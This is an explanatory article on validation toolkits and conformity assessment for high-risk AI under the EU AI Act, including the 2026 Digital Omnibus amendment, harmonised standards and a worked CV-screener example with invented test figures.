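# Validation toolkits and conformity assessment for AI systems

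## What AI validation and conformity assessment are

AI validation means checking that an artificial intelligence system is fit for its intended purpose. Conformity assessment is a broader and older practice of showing whether a product, process, service, system, person or body meets stated requirements. Governments have used it for decades to keep unsafe machinery, toys and medical devices off the market. It applies to AI mainly through the European Union's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, which came into force in August 2024. The Act requires the provider of a "high-risk" system to put it through a conformity assessment before it is sold or first used. The provider is whoever develops the system, or has it developed, and markets it under their own name. A 2026 amendment, the "Digital Omnibus on AI", has postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems.

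The evidence for a conformity assessment comes partly from documents and partly from running the system. Validation toolkits help with both. They are software packages, often with a checklist, that test an AI system against stated properties such as accuracy or fairness and produce a report.

Suppose a company sells a program that reads CVs and shortlists applicants for interview. Under the EU AI Act, the company is the provider, and an employer that uses the program is a deployer. *Conformity Assessments under the EU AI Act* (Serban, Rovilos and Demetzou, 2025), a guide from the Future of Privacy Forum and the software vendor OneTrust, gives recruitment as an example of a high-risk use. People would ask whether the program finds the right applicants, whether it treats one group worse than another, whether the company kept proper records, and whether anyone should take the company's word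 for any of this.

### Tests, validations, audits and certificates

People use these terms loosely, but the international standard ISO/IEC 17000 defines most of them. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC published the current edition as ISO's *Conformity assessment* (2020), which ISO reviewed and confirmed in 2025. SIST's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the Slovenian edition, has the same text. It defines conformity assessment as a "demonstration that specified requirements are fulfilled". Nobody can therefore assess the conformity of the CV screener until somebody has stated what it must do, and "Is this AI any good?" is too vague to assess. A note to the definition adds that the outcome can be negative, which is easy to forget when vendors publish only positive outcomes.

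In the same vocabulary, a test determines one or more characteristics of a thing according to a procedure. Running the screener on a batch of applications and counting its mistakes is a test. The result is a measurement, which becomes a pass or a fail only when someone compares it with a requirement. Many requirements involve nothing to measure, such as a requirement that the company record where its training data came from. Checking the company's files for that record is a process check.

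Definitions of validation vary. ISO/IEC 17000 defines it as confirming that a claim is plausible for a specific intended use, and verification as confirming that a claim is true, typically a claim about something that has already happened. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (Bisconti and Galisai, 2026) draws the distinction in a way that suits software better, with verification concerning the product and validation concerning the fit between the product and its purpose. If the specification requires the screener to read PDF files and return a score from 0 to 100, checking that it does so is verification. A screener can pass that check and still fail validation, which tests whether high scores pick out people who can do the job.

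Machine-learning engineers also use the term "validation set", meaning data they hold back to tune a model while building it. The AI Act follows this usage when it refers to training, validation and testing data. A good score on a validation set is weak evidence that the model is fit for purpose, because the engineers used the same data to tune it.

An audit gathers information about a system, a process or an organisation and evaluates it against requirements the auditor set beforehand. An auditor of the screener might rerun a test, but would more likely read the test report and ask who chose the test applicants, who approved the release and what happened to complaints.

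Certification, the last step in the sequence, is a third party's written statement that the item assessed meets the requirements. A company's own statement about its product is called a declaration. ISO's web page *Conformity assessment* explains that ISO does not certify anyone. A firm that advertises an "ISO certificate" got it from another body. A certificate alone is not a legal guarantee.

Conformity assessment is the umbrella over all of this. Testing, validation, auditing and certification are activities within it.

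### First, second and third parties

The standard classifies assessors by their interest in the result. A first party provides the thing being assessed, or is itself that thing. A second party, such as a buyer, has a user's interest in it. A third party is independent of the provider and has no user's interest. The SIST text gives regulators who protect consumers as an example of a second party, because they represent users.

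| Activity | The company that sells the screener (first party) | An employer that buys it (second party) | An independent body (third party) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test | Runs it on applications with known answers | Tries it on last year's applicants | Repeats the measurements in its own laboratory |
| Validation | Checks that high scores pick out people who can do the job | Checks that they do so for its own vacancies | Examines the evidence for the company's claim |
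| Audit | Reviews its own development and release process | Reviews the supplier before signing a contract | Reviews the company as part of certification |
| Written statement of conformity | Declaration | No standard term exists | Certification |
| Conformity assessment as a whole | Internal control, in the AI Act's terms | Acceptance against the contract | Assessment by a notified body, where the law calls for one |

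Control decides which column an assessor belongs in. If the company hires a consultant to carry out an internal audit under its direction, the audit is still first-party, however impressive the consultant's letterhead. Payment alone does not settle the matter, because certification bodies also charge the firms they assess. That arrangement has its critics. Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*, who work at Germany's national accreditation body, note that scholars object to leaving assessments to private bodies with contracts with the providers. The EU's answer is accreditation: one public, non-profit authority in each country checks that the private assessors are competent and keeps watching them afterwards. (The article comes from people inside one of those authorities, which is worth bearing in mind.)

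Third-party work costs time and money, so it makes sense mainly where a failure would be serious or where buyers will not trust the seller. ANSI, the American standards institute, lists both high risk and market demand among the reasons for third-party testing, but notes that first and second parties can test too. Outsiders are not always better able to find faults. In *The ‘Blue Guide’ on the implementation of EU product rules 2022*, the European Commission (2022) accepts that with new and complex products, the manufacturer may be the one with the know-how to test them. It describes a compromise that some product laws allow, an in-house assessment body that has its own accreditation, does only assessment, and stays separate from design, production and sales. Companies that build AI seem to be manufacturers of this kind.

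### How EU product law works

The AI Act takes its regulatory approach from EU laws about physical goods. In 1979 the European Court of Justice ruled, in a case known as *Cassis de Dijon*, that a member state could keep out another state's products only if they failed "essential requirements". This raised the question of why EU laws should contain anything else. In 1985 the member states' ministers adopted what became known as the New Approach. Legislators would set only the essential requirements, preferably as results that a product must achieve, and leave the technical detail to standards. By the European Commission's count, some 27 directives followed this model, compared with about 700 traditional ones for industrial products, but the 27 covered entire sectors.

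In this scheme, the law sets the aims, standards supply methods for reaching and measuring them, and conformity assessment shows that a given product meets them. For the CV screener, the law requires an appropriate level of accuracy but gives no figure. A standard could describe how to measure accuracy and report the uncertainty. The company would follow that method, record the result in its technical documentation, and use it in the assessment to argue that the program satisfies the Act.

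Following a standard is voluntary, but companies have a strong incentive to do so. Once the Commission cites a European standard in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows it gets a "presumption of conformity", meaning that authorities presume its product meets the matching legal requirements. A company that uses another method has to prove that the method is good enough. Bisconti and Galisai describe the effect of the presumption as a shift in the burden of evidence. A company that follows the standard must still comply with the law, but it no longer has to defend its own approach in detail.

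The next problem was trust in the assessments themselves, since a French authority had little reason to believe a test report from a German factory. The EU addressed this with rules that it consolidated in 2008 as the New Legislative Framework. The European Parliament's research service (EPRS, 2026) describes the framework's two founding acts: a decision with model provisions for product laws, including the assessment procedures, and a regulation on accreditation. The decision gives legislators eight procedures to choose from, called modules and lettered A to H. Under module A, the manufacturer does all the checking itself. Under module G, a notified body, an independent assessor designated by a member state, verifies every unit. Under module H, the notified body assesses the manufacturer's whole quality management system, meaning its documented procedures for designing, testing and releasing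 products.

Legislators are supposed to choose among the conformity assessment modules according to risk and complexity, and the European Commission suggests module A for simple products that pose little risk to the public. The AI Act fits poorly with that advice. Jacobs and colleagues show that it classifies hiring systems as high-risk but prescribes internal control for them, with no notified body involved.

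Whichever procedure applies, the manufacturer is responsible for the result, even if it hires an outside laboratory. It draws up the declaration of conformity and, where the law requires, puts the CE marking on the product. Responsibility can shift when another company sells the product under its own name. For example, a recruitment agency that sold the CV screener under its own brand would take on the duties of a provider, including the conformity assessment. Authorities can still check products after they reach the market.

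Serban and colleagues list what the assessment of a high-risk AI system must cover:

- risk management
- data and data governance
- technical documentation
- record-keeping
- transparency towards deployers
- human oversight
- accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity

Only the last of these mainly involves running the system and measuring its output. Most of the others require documents or observation of how people work with the system. A toolkit that computes excellent metrics may therefore not cover most of the list.

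It is also unclear how well a scheme for machinery transfers to AI. Standards rely on methods that independent laboratories can repeat with consistent results. Bisconti and Galisai point out that the same model can give different outputs for the same input, that its behaviour depends on data the provider may not control, and that frequent updates can make a launch-day evaluation out of date. They conclude that standards are still necessary, because without them every provider would devise its own proof of conformity and every assessor would have to judge it from scratch. That seems right, but it does not show that good standards are achievable.

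According to a document published by the European Parliament (2026), the Commission consulted on a revision of the New Legislative Framework between November 2025 and February 2026 and planned a proposal for the third quarter of 2026. A new regulation on standardisation has also been proposed. In *New Standardisation Regulation* (2026), a sponsored statement published by EUbusiness, three small-business groups welcome parts of the proposal but fear that it would confine their role to standards that support EU legislation.

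### Four kinds of tool

The most basic validation toolkits are libraries of metrics. For example, Fairlearn, an open-source package that began at Microsoft, compares a model's predictions with the correct answers and computes error rates for each group of people. The programmer chooses the metric and decides what value is acceptable.

Government toolkits, of which Singapore's AI Verify is the best known, combine such measurements with questions about process. Benchmark suites derived from law attach tests to the provisions of a legal text. COMPL-AI, from ETH Zurich, the Bulgarian institute INSAIT and the company LatticeFlow AI, does this for language models under the AI Act, so it would be of little use for a CV screener that contains no language model. The fourth kind is the questionnaire. An expert group that advised the European Commission published one in 2020, the Assessment List for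 Trustworthy AI (ALTAI). Developers fill it in about their own systems, so its results depend on how honest and well informed they are.

A company can use a report from any of these tools as evidence in a conformity assessment, but the report is not a certificate, and running the tool does not complete the assessment.

### The CV screener's test results

Suppose the company tries its program on 2,000 test applicants, half from group A and half from group B. The groups could be men and women, or younger and older people. The company knows which applicants are qualified for the job but doesn't give the program that information. The figures are invented.

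| Group | Applicants | Qualified, shortlisted | Qualified, rejected | Unqualified, shortlisted | Unqualified, rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 360 | 40 | 60 | 540 |
| B | 1,000 | 240 | 60 | 70 | 630 |

Group A contains 400 qualified applicants and group B contains 300. In statistics, a "positive" is a case that the system picks out, which here means an applicant on the shortlist. A true positive is a qualified applicant who made the shortlist, and there are 360 in group A and 240 in group B. A false positive is an unqualified applicant who made the shortlist, and there are 60 in group A and 70 in group B.

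The 40 qualified people the program rejected in group A and the 60 in group B are false negatives. The 540 unqualified people it rejected in group A and the 630 in group B are true negatives.

An employer wastes an interview on a false positive and soon finds out. A false negative deprives a qualified applicant of the chance of a job, and in ordinary use probably nobody notices, because employers seldom follow up the people they reject. The test reveals false negatives only because somebody judged all 2,000 applicants independently of the program. If those judgements were wrong or biased, the errors or bias affect every number in the table.

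## Finding out which assessment procedure applies

The company that makes the CV screener has a table of test results and needs to know whether anyone outside the company must examine them before the first sale. Under Article 43 of the AI Act, this depends on what the system is for and what kind of product, if any, it is part of, not on how well the screener did on the 2,000 test applicants.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act, rewrote only one paragraph of Article 43, the one on regulated products. Older guides are therefore still right about the procedure for hiring software, but wrong about the dates and about medical devices. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a copy of the Act from the law firm Osborne Clarke, conveniently marks additions in green and deletions in red.

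### Checking whether the system is high-risk

Only high-risk systems need a conformity assessment. Under Article 6 of the Act, a system is high-risk if it has a use listed in Annex III or is part of a product that EU law already regulates, such as a lift or a medical device. The uses in Annex III cover biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections.

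Point 4 of Annex III covers recruitment, including software that filters job applications and evaluates candidates. Article 6(3) exempts systems that pose no significant risk, for instance because they perform a narrow procedural task. A program that only converted CVs to a common layout might qualify, but the CV screener would not, because it influences who gets an interview. The Act also denies the exemption to any Annex III system that profiles people, and profiling includes using personal data to predict job performance.

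A provider that relies on the exemption makes the judgement itself. It must write down its reasons and register the system in an EU database. The amendment shortened the registration form for these systems but kept the duty to register.

### Article 43 as a decision procedure

For a high-risk system, the provider can work through Article 43 in this order:

1. If one of the product laws in Section A of Annex I covers the system, follow the assessment procedure in that law. This applies even if the system also has a use listed in Annex III.
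2. If no such law applies and the system is biometric, find out whether harmonised standards cover the Act's requirements and whether the provider has applied them in full. If both are true, the provider may choose between internal control and a notified body. Otherwise it must go to a notified body.
3. For every other use in Annex III, carry out internal control.

"Common specifications", which the Commission can adopt itself when suitable standards are missing, can take the place of harmonised standards at the second step.

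| System | Procedure | Notified body | High-risk rules apply from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biometric, standards fully applied | Internal control (Annex VI) or outside assessment (Annex VII) | Provider's choice | 2 December 2027 |
| Biometric, standards missing or only partly applied | Annex VII | Yes | 2 December 2027 |
| Other Annex III uses, including the CV screener | Annex VI | No | 2 December 2027 |
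| AI in a product under Section A of Annex I, such as a medical device | The product law's procedure, plus parts of Annex VII | Yes, unless the product law allows self-assessment against standards | 2 August 2028 |

The biometric category covers remote identification (such as picking a face out of a crowd), sorting people by physical features, and emotion recognition. It excludes systems that only confirm a person's claimed identity, such as a fingerprint lock. *Article 43*, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, offers a choice between the two procedures, but that choice has little practical effect until the relevant standards exist. If Annex VII applies and the system is for police, immigration or asylum authorities, a public market surveillance authority replaces the notified body.

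The CV screener falls under the third step, so it needs no outside assessor. The company may hire one if its customers want reassurance, but the certificate has no role under Article 43.

Under the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), a face-recognition system can need assessment by a notified body, but a program that helps decide who gets a job cannot. According to its recitals, the Act limits outside assessment "at least in an initial phase" because professional certifiers had experience of product safety and the risks here are of a different kind. Article 43 lets the Commission extend Annex VII to the other Annex III uses later, after considering how well internal control works and whether there are enough notified bodies. Companies that make hiring software may therefore not always be able to rely on self-assessment.

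### Internal control, step by step

Annex VI, reproduced in DATUREX's *Annex VI Conformity assessment procedure based on internal control*, fits on half a page and requires the provider to make three checks.

The provider first verifies that its quality management system complies with Article 17, which requires written policies and procedures for areas including design, testing, data management, risk management and the reporting of serious incidents. The CV-screening company would look for a written procedure specifying who tests each new version, how often and against what, since good test results alone do not meet this requirement.

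Next, the provider examines the technical documentation to judge whether the system meets the Act's requirements, including those on risk management, accuracy and cybersecurity. The table of test results, which shows that the program rejected 100 of the 700 qualified applicants, belongs in this file. Someone at the company has to decide whether that is accurate enough for a hiring tool, and no outsider reviews the decision before the sale.

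The last check is whether the design and development process and the plan for monitoring the system after release match the documentation. If the documentation describes a model trained on applications from 2019 to 2024, but the engineers later added the 2025 applications, the documentation is wrong. This check matters because everyone who looks at the system later will start from the documentation.

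Annex VI does not require any particular test, and the assessment is a one-off. Jacobs and colleagues point out that Annex VI has no counterpart to the continuing surveillance in Annex VII, so nobody is required to check on a schedule whether the provider still follows its own procedures. The amendment did not change this. The provider must monitor the system in use, and authorities can investigate it, but neither activity repeats the assessment.

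The amendment lets small and medium-sized enterprises with no partner or linked companies comply with parts of the quality management requirement in a simplified way. Previously only the very smallest firms could do this. Small companies and somewhat larger "mid-caps" may also use a simplified technical documentation form, which the Commission must draw up. The required level of protection stays the same.

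### Assessment by a notified body, step by step

Under Annex VII, an outside assessor, called a notified body, approves both the organisation and the system. Springlex's *Annex VII Conformity based on an assessment of the quality management system* reproduces the text. A company that sells face recognition for use in railway stations, for example, applies to one notified body, lists the AI systems that its quality management system covers, submits the documentation and declares that it has not made the same application elsewhere. The declaration stops the company from applying to several notified bodies at once and choosing the most lenient.

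The notified body then decides whether the quality management system satisfies Article 17 and gives its reasons. If the company later wants to change that system, it must tell the notified body, which decides whether to reassess it.

The notified body starts its examination of the AI system itself with the technical documentation. Where its task requires this, it gets full access to the training, validation and test data. It can ask for more evidence or further tests, and it must carry out adequate tests of its own if the provider's tests do not satisfy it. It can also demand access to the trained model, including its parameters, but only once other reasonable means have proved insufficient.

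If the system passes, the notified body issues a certificate. If it fails because of its training data, the notified body must explain in its refusal what was wrong with the data, and the company must retrain the model before applying again. After approval, the notified body carries out periodic audits, during which it may test the system again.

For the CV screener, the practical difference would be large. A notified body could repeat the test on new applicants, or ask who decided which of the 2,000 were qualified. Under Annex VI, the company assesses its own system, so it would make these checks only if it chose to.

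The amendment also gave the AI Office, the Commission's own AI regulator, a role in some of these assessments. The new Article 75 makes it the sole supervisor of two kinds of AI system: those whose provider, or another company in the same group, also developed the underlying general-purpose model, and those that are, or form part of, very large online platforms or search engines. There are exceptions; for example, the first kind excludes AI in regulated products. When a system it supervises needs third-party assessment, the AI Office is responsible for the assessment, and the Commission must delegate the work to a notified body, which the provider pays directly.

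In practice this seems to concern mainly biometric systems, because few other systems that the AI Office supervises need a notified body. If a company that trains general-purpose models sold its own CV screener, the AI Office, rather than a national authority, would normally supervise the screener, but the company would still do the conformity assessment itself.

### AI inside regulated products

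A maker of diagnostic software may already have to satisfy a notified body under the EU's Medical Devices Regulation. A separate procedure for AI would require a second application and a second file, and perhaps involve a second assessor who disagrees with the first. The Commission set out to prevent this before it drafted the Act, so Article 43 adds the AI requirements to the assessment that the product law already prescribes. Another reason to combine them is that a body that knows how a misread scan can harm a patient is well placed to judge which of the software's errors matter.

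AI in a product is high-risk only if it is a safety component of the product or the product itself, and the product law also requires a third-party assessment. The amendment narrows both conditions. AI that only adds convenience or improves performance no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health or safety. A third-party assessment required solely because of other risks, such as radio interference, no longer counts towards the second condition.

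Jacobs and colleagues went through the laws in Section A of Annex I and built a table that matches every product category with the assessment procedures open to its manufacturer. Each of the EU's eight standard assessment modules appears at least once. They also found two weaknesses, one in how the Act classifies systems and one in what the assessors check.

If a product law lets the manufacturer assess the product without a third party, the AI inside it is not high-risk, even when it is a safety component, and the Act's requirements for high-risk systems do not apply. Legislators mostly drew up the product categories without AI in mind, so adding AI can make a product more dangerous without moving it into a stricter category.

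Custom-made medical devices are the worst case Jacobs and colleagues found. Software that informs treatment decisions belongs to the highest medical risk class if a mistake could kill the patient, and it normally needs a notified body. Custom-made devices are exempt from that requirement unless they are class III implants. Custom-made diagnostic software can therefore be in the highest medical risk class but outside the AI Act's high-risk class. Jacobs and colleagues think the legislators probably did not intend this and call for an urgent correction. The amendment contains no such correction, so the finding still holds.

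Manufacturers of some products, such as certain toys, can avoid using a notified body by following harmonised standards. Read literally, Article 6 would leave AI in these products out of the high-risk class, because the law does not strictly require a third-party assessment. Jacobs and colleagues argue that this AI does belong in the class. Article 43 sets conditions for high-risk systems whose manufacturers use this option, and those conditions would be pointless if no such system were high-risk.

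The amended text appears to support them. It confirms that a high-risk classification does not remove the option, which implies that the two can coexist. But the manufacturer may use the option only if it has also applied harmonised standards or common specifications that cover all the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Otherwise, it needs a notified body.

**Quality management.** Several product procedures involve no audit of the manufacturer's quality management. For example, an assessor might examine a sample of the product and leave the manufacturer to ensure that the rest match it. That may be enough for a gas boiler, but Jacobs and colleagues argue that it is not enough for AI, because a system that keeps learning, or whose workings nobody can fully inspect, may behave differently after the examination. How the manufacturer handles such changes then matters as much as the system's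 condition when it was examined.

The article is out of date on this point. The journal accepted it in March 2026 and published it on 17 July, a week before the amendment appeared. The new Article 43(3) requires an assessment of quality management for AI in products under Section A, and also applies Annex VII's rules on continuing surveillance.

Jacobs and colleagues had seen the Commission's proposal for this change and spotted a new problem in it. The proposal added the quality management audit but deleted the provisions on examining the documentation and testing the system. Under some product procedures, an assessor could then have approved the organisation without assessing the AI. The final text keeps both sets of checks, so that danger has passed as well. (The European Union's legislators describe the change as a "technical correction", which is a modest name for adding an audit.)

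The surveillance rules in Annex VII are written for cases where a notified body does the surveillance, and the amended article does not explain how they apply to a manufacturer that assesses itself against standards.

The amendment moved machinery to Section B of Annex I, alongside cars and aircraft, where Article 43 does not apply. The Commission must instead write matching AI requirements into the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. It must also decide by 2 August 2027 where equivalent requirements in the remaining Section A laws can replace the Act's, provided overall protection does not fall. Disagreement over how Annex I should treat regulated products delayed a deal that observers had expected in April, according to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

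The amendment strengthens the case for a single assessment, because the assessment now covers the organisation as well as the product. But the classification rule still allows a dangerous system to go without any AI assessment, and the aim of avoiding double assessment does not justify that.

### Declaration, CE marking and registration

Once the assessment is complete, the provider signs an EU declaration of conformity. In it, the provider identifies itself and the system, confirms that the system complies with the Act, and lists any harmonised standards it relied on. Because the CV screener processes personal data, its provider must also declare that the screener complies with EU data protection law. The provider keeps the declaration for ten years after the system goes on the market. A product that falls under several EU laws needs only one declaration for all of them.

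The next step is the CE marking. Software has no casing to print it on, so the Act allows a digital marking that users can find easily in the interface or through a machine-readable code. If a notified body took part in the assessment, its identification number follows the letters "CE". The CV screener's marking would have no number, so an employer who knows this rule can tell that the company assessed itself.

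The marking does not protect the company from product liability. Jacobs and colleagues advise providers to remember this where the assessment procedure has gaps, because a system can pass its assessment and still break mandatory safety rules.

Before the sale, the provider must also register itself and the system in the EU database. This duty covers the uses in Annex III, except that critical infrastructure systems go in national registers instead. The CV screener's entry would be public, unlike those for police and migration systems, and would include the declaration and the instructions for use. An employer that is a public authority must also register its use of the program.

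### Changes that require a new assessment

A system needs a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification", whether the provider sells the changed system to new customers or an existing customer keeps using it. Under the Act, a substantial modification is a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the original assessment, and that either affects compliance with the Act's requirements or alters the system's intended purpose.

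The CV-screening company would not have to repeat the assessment after fixing a spelling mistake in the interface, but it would if it adapted the program to choose which employees to promote, because the program's purpose would have changed. Retraining the model on newer applications is harder to classify. For systems that keep learning after release, changes do not require a new assessment if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation. The company therefore has good reason to set out its retraining plans in detail before the first assessment. A plan vague enough to cover any change would defeat the purpose of this exemption, though the Act does not say how specific the plan must be.

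The rule also applies to customers, so an employer that substantially modifies the screener becomes its provider and must assess it. The amendment specifies that the original company must then give the employer adequate technical documentation, information about known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. The employer needs these to assess a system whose development it never saw.

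### The dates and the reasons for the delay

The high-risk rules were due to apply to Annex III systems on 2 August 2026 and to AI in regulated products a year later. The amendment moved the first date to 2 December 2027, a delay of 16 months for the CV screener, and the second to 2 August 2028, a delay of 12 months for the diagnostic software.

Summaries of the amendment give different dates for its adoption by the EU, mainly because several dates could count. The European Parliament (2026) adopted its position on 16 June, and the Council took its decision on 29 June. The Official Journal dates the regulation 8 July 2026, the day it was signed. The Journal published it on 24 July, and it came into force three days later, less than a week before the old deadline.

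The European Union's legislators say they delayed the date mainly because the technical standards and official guidance were late, as were the national authorities and the arrangements for assessing conformity. Keeping the date would have required companies to prove compliance without an agreed method, at a cost the legislators judged too high. The Commission had proposed starting the countdown to compliance only when the standards were ready, with a final deadline in case they never were. Parliament and the Council chose fixed dates instead, as the law firm Cuatrecasas explains in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). Companies can plan around fixed dates, but those dates will apply even if the standards aren't ready.

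If the company lawfully sells its first copy of the screener before 2 December 2027, it can keep selling that version, including to new customers, without a conformity assessment. This exemption ends if the company significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design has not changed.

The exemption may not last long, because most software changes often. Still, it gives the company a reason to release the screener early and then put off major improvements, even ones that would make it reject fewer qualified applicants.

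## Turning legal requirements into criteria that can be tested

Article 15 of the AI Act requires a high-risk system to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to perform consistently throughout its life, but sets no numerical thresholds. The CV screener shortlisted 600 of the 700 qualified applicants in its test, or about 86%, and nothing in the Act settles whether that is enough.

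Article 9 also requires providers to test against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that they defined beforehand and that suit the system's purpose. It does not set the values of those thresholds. The provider therefore has to decide what to measure, how to measure it, what value counts as a pass, and what record will convince someone who wasn't there.

### Breaking an article into checks

Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act*, divided the Act's rules for high-risk systems into parts small enough to check. They grouped these parts under seven principles from the European Commission's expert group, such as transparency and human oversight, and four duties that the principles barely cover: quality management, risk management, technical documentation and record-keeping. They list 48 narrower requirements under these 11 headings,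 and 66 ways of checking them. The checks come mostly from ISO standards and auditors' manuals, and from research articles where those lack detail.

They label every check as a control, which is a process check, or a test, and note whether it concerns the data, the model, the company's processes or the finished product. Their tables contain 53 controls and 13 tests. Five of the tests come under Article 15, and these include overloading the system, breaking parts of it on purpose and having people attack it.

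Accuracy itself gets only one check, on calibration, which means that the model's confidence matches its results. If a calibrated screener gives 100 applicants a 70% chance of being qualified, about 70 of them are. That is a useful property, but a poor substitute for accuracy. In the test, 700 of the 2,000 applicants were qualified, so a program that gave every applicant a 35% chance would be perfectly calibrated and could not tell any two of them apart. A provider that relied on this row alone would miss the main question about its product. (Buscemi and colleagues do warn that their list is not exhaustive.)

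None of the 66 checks has a numerical pass mark. Nor does the case study, an AI system for detecting cyberattacks on the internal networks of vehicles made by the Swedish company Scania, include any. Its completed table requires evidence of the detection rate and of the delay under heavy traffic, but sets no minimum rate or maximum delay. A provider can use the mapping to get from an article to a type of test, but still has to find the threshold.

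### A full row for the CV screener

The company could fill in a row for accuracy like this. The figures are again invented.

| Step | Entry |
|---|---|
| Legal requirement | Article 15: an appropriate level of accuracy |
| Intended purpose | Choosing which applicants to interview |
| Main harm | A qualified applicant loses the chance of a job, and nobody notices |
| Metric | Share of qualified applicants who reach the shortlist |
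| Acceptance criterion | At least 85%, provided that at least 80% of the people on the shortlist are qualified |
| Test | Run the release version once on 2,000 new applications, after recruiters who cannot see its scores have judged each applicant |
| Evidence | The criterion, signed and dated before the run; a signed report with the version, the data and all the counts |
| If it fails | No release; test the next version on different applications |

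The harm determines which metric to use. The 80% condition is there because a program that shortlisted everybody would score 100% on the metric but be useless to an employer.

The 85% needs a reason too. Suppose that experienced recruiters, screening similar applications by hand, shortlisted 80% of the qualified people, and the company decided that its program should do clearly better. Someone could object that the recruiters were in a hurry, or that five percentage points is a small improvement for a program that will screen far more people than they did. But this explanation gives people reasoning to dispute, which they would not have if the sales department had simply picked a round number.

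To pass, the program had to shortlist at least 595 of the 700 qualified applicants, and it shortlisted 600. It also met the other condition, since 600 of the 730 people on the shortlist, or 82%, were qualified.

A slightly different criterion would have reversed the result. If the company had required 85% in each group, the program would have failed, because it shortlisted only 240 of the 300 qualified applicants in group B, or 80%. It would also have failed if the company had required a margin for chance, since a different set of 2,000 applicants could easily have produced a result just under 85%. The company can defend any of these criteria, provided it chose the criterion before the test. Otherwise, people will naturally suspect that it picked the one the program met.

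The Act requires the technical documentation to include signed and dated test reports and an explanation of why the metrics are appropriate. The provider must also declare the system's accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use, so an employer can at least see them before relying on the program. The same steps work for robustness, with a metric such as the share of decisions that change when someone alters only the layout of a CV.

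Not every company has people who can fill in such a row. In *Navigating AI Conformity*, Von Zahn and colleagues (2025) name a lack of skilled experts and ambiguous guidelines among the main obstacles. Unlike Buscemi and colleagues, who start from the law, they started with the people who would do the assessing. They interviewed experts, used the interviews to decide what an assessment tool should do, built a demonstration version and showed it to five focus groups. The tool partly automates the assessment of properties such as fairness and explainability, and is meant to help the owner of an AI system discuss the results with outsiders such as regulators.

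The second purpose deserves more attention than it usually gets, because a regulator who can't follow why the company chose its metric can't challenge it. Focus groups can show whether people find a tool clear and useful, but not whether a system that gets good results in it is safe to sell. Automation also doesn't help much with the hardest entry in the row, because software can divide 600 by 700 but people have to decide how many missed applicants are too many.

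### How a standard gets its legal effect

Most providers would rather point to a standard than defend a figure of their own. A standard gives a presumption of conformity only after a series of steps, which begins with a request from the European Commission. For the AI Act, the Commission sent its first request to two European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, in 2023 and replaced it in 2025 with a version that matched the final law. The request covers Articles 9 to 15 on the requirements for high-risk systems, Article 17 on quality management and Article 43 on conformity assessment.

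A joint committee of the two organisations, JTC 21, writes the drafts, and national standards bodies comment and vote on them. Bisconti and Galisai explain that single words matter a great deal, because "shall" marks a requirement and "should" only a recommendation. Annex Z matches the clauses of the standard to provisions of the law. They warn that a vague match weakens the presumption of conformity and makes lawsuits more likely.

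The Commission then checks whether the text satisfies the law and its own request. According to Bisconti and Galisai, independent consultants examine Annex Z for the Commission. But the Commission told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that it would use its own experts for the AI standards. About a dozen officials practised in February 2025 by reviewing all the drafts. If the Commission is satisfied, it cites the standard in the Official Journal, and the presumption of conformity begins. Parliament or a member state can still object, and the Commission may then keep, restrict or withdraw the citation.

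### What EN 18286 covers

EN 18286:2026, on quality management systems, was the first standard for high-risk AI to complete this process. Its public enquiry, when national bodies comment, ran from October 2025 to January 2026 (Adam Leon Smith, *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*). CEN and CENELEC adopted the standard on 12 July 2026, and its citation took effect on 14 October (Digital Policy Alert, *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*, 2026).

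EN 18286 supports Article 17, which requires a quality management system, but following the standard does not by itself show that a provider meets the Act's other requirements. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) mentions measures on risk management, human oversight, data quality and cybersecurity, all of which have their own articles in the Act. A quality management system needs procedures for these subjects, but a provider can have a risk management procedure without meeting Article 9, or a procedure for testing accuracy while its program is not accurate enough for Article 15. The standard also has to address how the quality system produces the technical documentation required by Article 11, as Smith notes, but the provider must still write that documentation.

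For the CV-screening company, EN 18286 could help settle who approves the 85% criterion, who may change it and where the signed copy goes. If the company follows the standard, authorities will presume that its quality management satisfies Article 17, but that presumption does not cover the program's rejection of the 100 qualified applicants.

Many companies already use ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems published in 2023, and some are certified to it. The standard gives no presumption of conformity with the AI Act, because the Commission has not cited it as a harmonised standard under the Act. An international standard can give this presumption only if European standards organisations adopt it as a European standard and align it with the Act, and the Commission then cites it.

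Buscemi and colleagues point out that ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for managing processes but doesn't include procedures for verifying compliance with the AI Act. They still use it as a source for many of their checks on logs, version control and documentation. A company that has kept records for ISO/IEC 42001 can therefore reuse them as evidence, but it must itself argue that they satisfy the Act.

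### The standards still in draft

The standards that matter most for testing are not finished. The prefix "prEN" marks a draft European standard.

| Subject | Draft | Main article supported | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | 9 | Draft, not cited |
| Quality and governance of datasets | prEN 18284 | 10 | Draft, not cited |
| Managing bias | prEN 18283 | 10 | Draft, not cited |
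| Accuracy and robustness | prEN 18229-2 | 15 | Draft, not cited |
| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | 15 | Draft, not cited |

In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC adopted exceptional measures to speed up the work. A draft that wins the vote at the enquiry stage can now go straight to publication, and the aim was to deliver the standards by the last quarter of 2026, according to a summary on the Longterm Wiki. A standard has legal effect only once its citation is in force, which took three months from adoption for EN 18286. At that pace, a standard adopted at the end of 2026 would have legal effect in spring 2027. That would leave about eight months before the postponed rules apply to the CV screener, which is a short time for a company that may have to collect new test data.

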